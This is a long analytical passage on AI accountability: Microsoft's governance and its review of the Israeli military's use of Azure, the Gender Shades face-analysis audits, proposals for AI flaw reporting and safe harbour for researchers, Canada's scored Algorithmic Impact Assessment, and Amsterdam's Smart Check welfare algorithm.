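Microsoft organises its programme around the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Under the framework's four functions, an organisation governs AI by setting policies and responsibilities, maps the risks of a system in the setting where it is used, measures those risks, and manages them by deciding how to respond. The framework is voluntary and NIST does not certify companies that use it, so a company that says it follows the framework is describing its own procedures.

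Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, also published in 2023. Microsoft has certificates covering products that include Copilot Health and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, compare the standard to ISO 9001, which requires a company to have a system for managing quality but sets no requirements for particular products. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for individual systems, such as what they must log. For Copilot Health, certification is evidence that Microsoft has procedures for finding and reducing risks, but it does not show patients how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

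Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. They held a workshop to help developers apply the AI Act, because developers at a certified organisation may not know the rules for each product. The developers favoured requirements that would help users or their own work, but saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. The study covers one small company and was done by an insider, but it shows that engineers at a firm with certified procedures can still regard some of the checks as paperwork.

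### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft's internal reviews focus on what it builds, and a 2025 case showed that it may know little about how customers use its services. In February the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, in the war in Gaza, and some employees protested. In May, Microsoft (2025) published the findings of a first review, conducted internally and with an unnamed outside firm. After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

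On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process vast numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, 2025). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

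Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. The review was still under way but had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as saying that the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not look at the ministry's data. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers.

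Both reviews therefore relied on Microsoft's staff and records. The second probably got further because the journalists had told the investigators what to look for. The investigators used records that already belonged to Microsoft, so the company might have found some of this evidence earlier without opening a customer's files.

The impact assessment process was not well suited to finding it. Teams assess the uses they intend or can foresee, and for a platform with many possible uses, Microsoft tells them in its guide to list "one or a few examples". Ordinary cloud storage may not count as an AI system at all. The Sensitive Uses team reviews systems that Microsoft builds for particular customers, but when a customer builds its own system on Azure, Microsoft relies mainly on its terms of service, which it can enforce only if it learns of a breach. There are good reasons to limit what Microsoft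 can see, since hospitals and banks would not want a cloud provider to read their files.

The surveillance data was probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could not end the surveillance by withdrawing its own services.

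In Bovens's terms, the press acted as a forum because journalists questioned Microsoft publicly and it had to explain itself, with its reputation at risk. Employees also applied pressure, and The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen were fired or arrested after protests. In October, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by Israeli authorities. None of them could compel the company to do so. The 2026 transparency report covers the months when Microsoft disabled the services, but its chapters on developing, releasing and using AI do not mention the case.

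### Research on industry practice

There is now a large body of research on how companies other than Microsoft put responsible AI into practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, through contextual inquiry, and two ran controlled experiments.

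The review found progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and in-house testing tools. Some employers count good documentation when they measure staff performance. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they said the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

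But many practitioners still lack training and support from their employers, and the available tools often don't fit their work. Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that companies formally required fairness testing without providing staff who knew how to do it. Some practitioners feared that documentation would become a compliance exercise. Companies have begun to consult users and other outsiders, but often struggle to involve them meaningfully. Their input matters because their priorities can differ from those of practitioners. One survey found that the American public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did.

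Five of the nine researchers, including the first two, list Microsoft Research as their employer, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. That is a reason for caution, although many of their findings are unflattering to companies. The sample is also narrow, since only nine studies included participants from Asia. A more serious limitation is that interviews and surveys mostly record what employees say about their work. They can show that more companies test for bias than before, but not whether those tests have made AI systems less harmful to the people subject to them. Deng and colleagues recommend more long-term studies inside companies, and regulation that looks beyond whether a company has followed correct procedure.

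## Face analysis software: audits by outside researchers

Many companies sell AI as an online service. A customer's program might send in a photograph and get back a guess about the person in it. Anyone who can open an account can audit the service without the company's consent, by sending in photographs whose correct answers they already know and counting the mistakes for different groups of people. The company may not know about the test until it is over, and it does not choose the auditor, whereas employers do choose the auditors for the bias audits of hiring tools that New York City requires.

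Auditors who work this way have only black-box access, so they can measure a fault but not explain it. They also take a legal risk, because a company's terms of service may forbid such testing, and in the United States the testing may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, began studying face analysis software after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She described the experience to Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, later tested commercial products that classify faces as male or female.

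### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined the photographs that researchers were already using to test face analysis software. In two standard collections, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of one, a US government collection, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score more than 95 per cent.

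They therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin tones towards the darker or lighter end of the human range. The new set was 21.3 per cent darker-skinned women, 25.0 per cent darker-skinned men, 23.3 per cent lighter-skinned women and 30.3 per cent lighter-skinned men.

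Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the portraits by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can have very different skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which has six skin types. A dermatologist decided the final labels. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that an error of one step would usually not change a portrait's group. The scale is not ideal for this purpose, since three of its six types can describe people whom others see as White. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only the labels "male" and "female" because the products offered no others. They acknowledged that these labels do not adequately describe transgender people.

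In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft and IBM and through Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
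| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's product misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women but only about one in 300 of the lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only the products' overall accuracy, which ranged from 88 to 94 per cent, would not have known about this gap. Testing by skin type alone would also have missed part of the problem, since Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men.

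One possible explanation for the difference was photograph quality. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses, so Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the 437 South African portraits separately. These were of comparable resolution and covered the widest range of skin types. The three products still misclassified between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent of the darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. Photograph quality therefore could not fully explain the difference. Skin colour might not be the whole cause either, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The researchers could not check this because they did not have access to that data.

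The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017. It did not name them, and the researchers made the names public in February 2018. This gave the companies some time to respond, much as security researchers warn a software maker before publishing a vulnerability.

### What changed after publication

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and all had reduced their errors most for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for this group fell from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, Face++'s from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. Raji later helped to develop the internal audit method at Google.

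The second test also covered two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's product, Rekognition, misclassified 31.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women, and a product from Kairos, a small American company, misclassified 22.5 per cent. Neither product misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Amazon's product in 2018 performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as those of IBM and Face++ had in 2017.

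This comparison suggests that publicity made a difference. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and IBM's new version was ready within 66 days. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, because no company would want to be the last to fix a shared fault.

However, it doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Five companies are also a small sample, and the three that the researchers named might have been planning better versions anyway. Kairos is also a poor comparison because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the publicity had reached it too.

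The companies might also have tuned their products to this test. The researchers had not shared their photographs, but the paper contained enough detail for others to collect the same ones, and IBM ran its own version of the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the researchers found. It had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent, whereas the researchers had counted every answer.

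### Amazon's objections

Confidence scores were also central to Amazon's reply. The day after the new results appeared, Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business AWS, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He made four main objections:

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and this says little about facial recognition, which matches one face to another and uses different technology.
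- They had not stated what confidence threshold they used. Amazon advised police to use only matches with a confidence of at least 99 per cent, and to treat these as one piece of evidence among several.
- They had used an old version, which Amazon had since improved.
- Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images found no significant difference between ethnic groups in the accuracy of gender classification. In a separate test of facial recognition, it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold.

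ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology think tank in Washington, also criticised journalists for confusing analysis with recognition.

Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. She argued that the software can give wrong answers high confidence scores, and asked how many customers had moved to Amazon's new version. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, she also pointed out that Amazon had not published the demographic make-up of its test images. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition told journalists, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

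In April 2019 at least 25 prominent AI researchers, including a recent Turing Award winner, asked Amazon to stop selling its facial-recognition technology to police (Metz and Singer, *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*). They also argued in their letter that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type in tests of such software (summarised by DevClass), which weakens Amazon's finding of no difference between ethnic groups. They worried, too, that officers would leave the final decision to the software.

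Amazon was right that an error in guessing gender is not a false match, and the researchers' figures don't measure how often Rekognition would have pointed police to the wrong person. Amazon's point about thresholds is less convincing. Its advice to use a 99 per cent threshold was for police matching faces, not for customers classifying gender, and at least one police customer did not follow it. A test that finds no false matches at such a strict setting also doesn't show how many true matches the software missed.

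Later in 2019, the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Many wrongly matched photographs of different people far more often when the faces were Black or Asian than when they were White. The rates of these false matches were 10 to 100 times higher, depending on the algorithm, and were often highest for African American women. The concern about unequal errors therefore applied to recognition too, although NIST's results do not establish how Amazon's product performed.

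The figures from 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. IBM has withdrawn its product, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender. Developers now commonly submit recognition software to NIST, which tests it on large collections of images and publishes the error rates. NIST can use far more faces than two researchers with a set of portraits, but it depends on developers to supply their software. Amazon said in 2019 that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

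### The sales pauses of 2020

The audits gave campaigners and politicians evidence to cite. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Amazon continued the sales. It changed its policy in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a Black man, in Minnesota.

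Within that month, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated the technology. The timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause, though the companies might have resisted the pressure more easily if nobody had documented the errors.

Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Computer Weekly noted that the pause had always had exceptions, such as for organisations searching for missing children and trafficking victims. An FBI project using Rekognition, then in its "initiation" phase, became public in January 2024. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether the project included face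 recognition, according to *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Rekognition can also analyse other things in images and video, so the project may not have broken the pause. But Amazon had set the terms of the pause itself, and outsiders had no way to check whether the project complied with them.

### Harms that remain when accuracy is equal

*Gender Shades* could show that a product worked badly for some people, but not whether police should use such products at all. Equal accuracy might even make some uses more harmful, because software that recognises everyone equally well is better suited to following people through a city or identifying them at a protest.

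Buolamwini herself wrote in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019) that Amazon's services "can be abused regardless of accuracy". In testimony to Congress that May, she asked for a moratorium on police adoption until there were adequate rules. She described a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop software that could search video for people by skin tone. Such software could automate racial profiling because it works. San Francisco had already banned city agencies from using face recognition.

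Another witness warned the House Oversight Committee that weak accuracy standards could lead to "checkbox certification", letting a company call its product safe and fair without considering how customers would use it. This is a form of audit washing. Even if the audit is honest, a company could cite good results on gender classification to defend a surveillance system.

Brad Smith of Microsoft thought a ban on all government use of face recognition would go too far and could be cruel, because the technology can also help diagnose rare diseases and find missing children. He cited police in New Delhi, who used it to look for 5,000 missing children. Delhi's High Court, however, questioned how well the project worked. Better error rates would help settle that question, but people would still have to decide how much surveillance to accept in return.

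Efforts to improve accuracy can also do harm. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had released the pictures for reuse, but the people in them had not agreed to their use in training face recognition software.

### Legal protection and flaw reporting

Buolamwini and Gebru had to devise their own way of warning the companies. Researchers who test chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems often still have to do the same. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who finds ways to attack AI models, said at a 2024 workshop that his process was to write a paper and put it online, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Raji said at the workshop that auditors lacked protection against retaliation and that the companies they audited faced little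 accountability.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises proposals by 34 researchers. The first is a standard report, which would describe the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. A company could then distinguish a rare accident from a systematic fault.

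The researchers also want companies to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith and follow published rules. Terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can otherwise deter people from looking for flaws. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* points out that a legal promise may not be enough, because a company can still suspend a researcher's account or limit the number of questions it accepts. That earlier proposal therefore also called for protection from these measures. It would not have protected researchers who ignored a company's disclosure rules or broke the law in other ways.

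The most ambitious of the 2025 proposals is a central office that would pass each report of a flaw to every company affected. A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed. Publishing the flaw at once could help attackers, so the office would set a delay before disclosure. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre says that people now either email a developer and hear nothing more or shame it on social media, and that neither ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

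Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now have channels for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels, including these and others run by public bodies and non-profit groups. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Google's programme and the main forms at Anthropic and OpenAI were for vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had another form for harmful content. Somebody who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group might struggle to find where to report it.

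The same researchers built a tool that turns one report into a file for several organisations. They released a demonstration version in July 2026, but it could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

Legal protection is less developed than reporting and mostly covers security research. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's reporting channel, says its programmes have reduced legal risk for participants. But Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the 2024 workshop that the law still needed to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. The 2025 proposals would have governments require safe harbours for such work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers*. EU law gives some researchers access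 to data from very large online platforms, but that access doesn't address the lack of legal protection.

Members of the U.S. Congress have concentrated on reporting. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June by two Democrats and a Republican, would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme. It would also support a national database of flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. A Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. A proposal that would cover only AI within the Department of Defense does include protected disclosures, but *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls its other details vague. A researcher wanting to test a company's chatbot for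 discrimination would still depend largely on that company's terms of service.

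## Canada: a scored impact assessment for government systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish impact assessments. Jane Philpott, then the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, launched it on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, and the Secretariat is its staff. New systems have had to comply since 1 April 2020. The Directive is a binding policy rather than an act of Parliament, so it applies to departments and not to companies.

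Before a department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines most of the safeguards.

### Which systems are covered

The Directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. The technology need not involve AI, and a system that applies simple rules written by staff is also covered. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as software that sorts applications by complexity, summarises a client's file for an officer or filters job applicants' résumés.

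The Directive has substantial exemptions. It covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that set the agency up. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, published by a company that sells digital services to governments, describes the agency as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments using security systems to follow as many of the rules as they can. Research projects are exempt too, as are systems from before April 2020 that nobody has significantly changed since. Software that only applies a criterion fixed in law, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt because it involves no judgement.

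### How the scoring works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 of these points and questions about the system's impact up to 52. The remaining points come from questions about the project, the technology and the type of decision. The mitigation answers have a separate maximum of 77 points, for measures such as consulting experts, testing data for bias, keeping records of each decision and protecting privacy.

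Mitigation only affects the result if it reaches a threshold:

- below 80 per cent of the maximum mitigation score, the current score equals the raw impact score
- at 80 per cent or above, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15 per cent of itself

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, then determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75 and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

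The deduction can therefore change which safeguards apply. A system with a raw score of 80 per cent would be at Level IV, but with enough mitigation points it would fall to 68 per cent and Level III, where it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval. A system at 55 per cent would fall to 47 per cent and Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Lowering the level makes some sense if the department has really reduced the risk, but the mitigation points depend on the department's own answers.

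### A worked example: two tools for work permits

In September 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) released an assessment of two tools for processing work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools sort applications by complexity. They can also record that an applicant is eligible if the application is routine. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and they use no machine learning.

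IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) lists the points for each answer, and the table adds them up by area. The maximums come from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which appears to be the version IRCC used.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
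| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 |
| Data | 22 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **52** | **126** |

The tools received four points for using personal information, four for combining data from several sources and four for connecting to other computer systems. IRCC also answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four more.

The mitigation score was 35 out of 46, or 76 per cent, two points short of the threshold for a deduction. IRCC lost points because it had done two limited privacy reviews but not a full privacy impact assessment. It also lost points for not publishing its procedures for testing data for bias and dealing with outdated data. Without the deduction, the current score stayed at 52, or 41 per cent of the maximum, which puts the tools at Level II. The deduction would have lowered the score to 44.2, or 35 per cent, which is still Level II.

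### What each level requires

The table shows the main requirements after amendments in 2023, as set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people apply | The same, plus a public description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation when a client is denied something | As Level II | As Level II |
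| Peer review | None | At least one expert | As Level II | At least two experts |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, departments must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and other identities. At every level they must test for bias before launch, monitor the results, consult their lawyers and offer any available means of appeal.

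The department must publish the peer review or a plain-language summary of it. However, the department chooses the reviewer, who may work elsewhere in government or for a paid contractor. An article in a peer-reviewed journal can replace the review.

IRCC's officers make the final decision on every work permit, which is more than Level II requires. Near a boundary between levels, a few points can change what a system must do. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing the workload of employment insurance claims scored 30 points and was rated Level I. It therefore needed neither peer review nor notice. If the maximum was again 126, three more points would have made both compulsory.

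### How far departments have complied

IRCC has published at least nine assessments using the questionnaire. It had published seven by December 2023, according to its answer to a parliamentary question in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists two more, on passports in April 2024 and study permit extensions in November 2025.

Departments did not have to publish before launch until 2023, when the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* introduced the earlier deadline. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discusses the timing of publication. IRCC's work permit assessment mentions a web notice that "was published on the day that the tools were launched". This suggests that the tools were already running when IRCC finished the document, though staff may have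 written it in advance for release that day.

Published assessments also do not cover all of the government's AI systems. When officials compiled the first public register of these systems in 2025, they drew on the assessments as well as access to information requests, answers to Parliament and other records, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Many AI systems are outside the Directive, which makes breaches harder to spot. An outsider who finds a system without a published assessment must work out whether it needed one before concluding that a department broke the rules.

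The Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose any consequence that the Financial Administration Act allows. But the Secretariat also maintains the questionnaire and helps departments fill it in. According to Button, the government has acknowledged in its periodic reviews that the Directive lacks independent enforcement and is vague about what makes an explanation "meaningful".

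### The 2025 changes and the position in 2026

The fourth review of the Directive led to amendments on 24 June 2025. The government said the amendments made systems more transparent, gave senior officials more responsibility and strengthened testing and monitoring. The questionnaire also grew from 51 to 65 risk questions and from 34 to 41 mitigation questions.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. Peer reviewers would examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. Before launch, the department would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent. The draft also removed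 a duty to release government-owned source code, which would leave outsiders with less to examine.

Button reports that department heads must now approve Level II as well as Level III systems, and that systems that predate the amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

Canada has not extended similar duties to companies through a general AI law. Its main attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament was dissolved before the 2025 election (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026, *Canada Trends and Developments*). The government introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, in June 2026.

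### What counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish harms from impacts. A harm is something that happens to people, such as losing a job because a permit came too late. An impact is what an assessment records in place of the harm, such as a rating of "economic interests". The people who design and complete an assessment help decide which harms it records and in what form. If they leave a harm out, a forum that relies on the assessment will not see it and cannot hold anyone responsible for it.

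The work permit assessment partly supports this. IRCC said that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but rated the tools' effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "little to no impact" because the tools can only approve eligibility. That fairly describes their direct effect, and they may also help everyone by giving officers more time for difficult cases. But applicants whom the tools do not classify as routine may wait longer than others, and if the rules classify one nationality as complex more often than another, its applicants will be delayed more often. The form had a single rating for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy together, so readers could have learned little about unequal delays even from an honest answer.

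Another example is the question of whether the algorithm would be a trade secret. IRCC answered no and received no points, though it also wrote that it might withhold the rules to protect the immigration system. Applicants can't examine withheld rules whatever the reason for the secrecy, but only commercial secrecy counted toward the score.

In the current version, the worst possible answers to every question about impact would add up to 52 points, or 31 per cent of the maximum, which is only enough for Level II. A very harmful system would probably collect points elsewhere as well, since it would be likely to use personal data and involve high stakes. The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is more worrying, because a department that has not investigated a risk gets the same score as one that has investigated it and found nothing.

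The Secretariat has corrected some of these omissions, and its staff call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The current version asks how well a system performs for people with different identities and how it uses protected characteristics such as race or sex. Consultation is now worth up to 10 mitigation points instead of 2, and departments must state whether it raised concerns. The outsiders IRCC had listed as consulted on the work permit tools included academics, unions, other governments and immigration lawyers, but no applicants. These revisions weaken the criticism of particular questions. They also support the broader argument by Metcalf and colleagues, because the same tools could score differently under the new questions without any change in their effect on applicants.

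### Self-assessment and its critics

The government presents the questionnaire as a way for departments to understand and manage their own risks. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase, when the system is still fairly easy to change, and again before launch to check that the answers match what they built. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and the design, and few outsiders would know all three as well as the department does. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study that included the Canadian form, found preliminary signs that filling in such forms could change students' views of a system's risks, though officials working to a deadline may respond differently.

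Publication is meant to compensate for the lack of an outside examiner, and it partly does. Anyone can read IRCC's answers, add up the points and notice that they include both a "very high" stake and four ratings of "little to no impact". Nobody outside Microsoft can check the company's internal assessments this way.

An influential early proposal for such assessments went further. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre then based at New York University, proposed that public agencies should:

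1. assess their own systems, including the effects on fairness and bias
2. give outside researchers a way to examine the systems over time
3. tell the public about each system before acquiring it
4. invite public comments and answer them
5. let people challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use of a system

Canada adopted the self-assessment and a duty to publish. Its peer review is a limited form of the researcher access, since it happens before launch and the department picks the reviewer. The Directive does not require a public comment period or give people a procedure for challenging an assessment.

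Critics object that no outsider has to approve the score. The Treasury Board must approve Level IV systems, but the department's own answers determine whether a system is Level IV. Level I systems also need no peer review, so a department that underestimates the risks enough avoids the expert who might have noticed. Departments have a reason to prefer low scores, since each higher level brings more work before launch. That does not show that they cheat, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the government's AI register, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives as well as on how organisations carry them out.

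If IRCC refuses a work permit, the applicant can reapply within 90 days or ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Both options address an officer's refusal, so an applicant who waited months because the tools had classified the case as complex would have no refusal to challenge, and the rules that caused the delay may be secret.

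## Amsterdam: a welfare algorithm built by the rules and abandoned

Canadian departments publish what they expect a system to do. Amsterdam went further with Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city measured whom the algorithm wrongly flagged, ran the same test on its caseworkers, consulted welfare recipients and let journalists examine the model. It cancelled the project in November 2023 after a trial on real applicants.

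### The scandals Amsterdam wanted to avoid

The Netherlands already had a bad record with such systems, as Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) recount in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

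Rotterdam scored people already on welfare. Its model used details such as the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports and how often they had emailed the city, according to Global Voices' *Undertones*. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the model was biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

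Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. When it began designing Smart Check in 2019, it wanted to show that a city could assess fraud risk fairly.

### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check algorithm was to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of their applications. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

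The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates how much each characteristic raises or lowers an applicant's risk score and adds up the results, so staff can see what produced a high score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age. The developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

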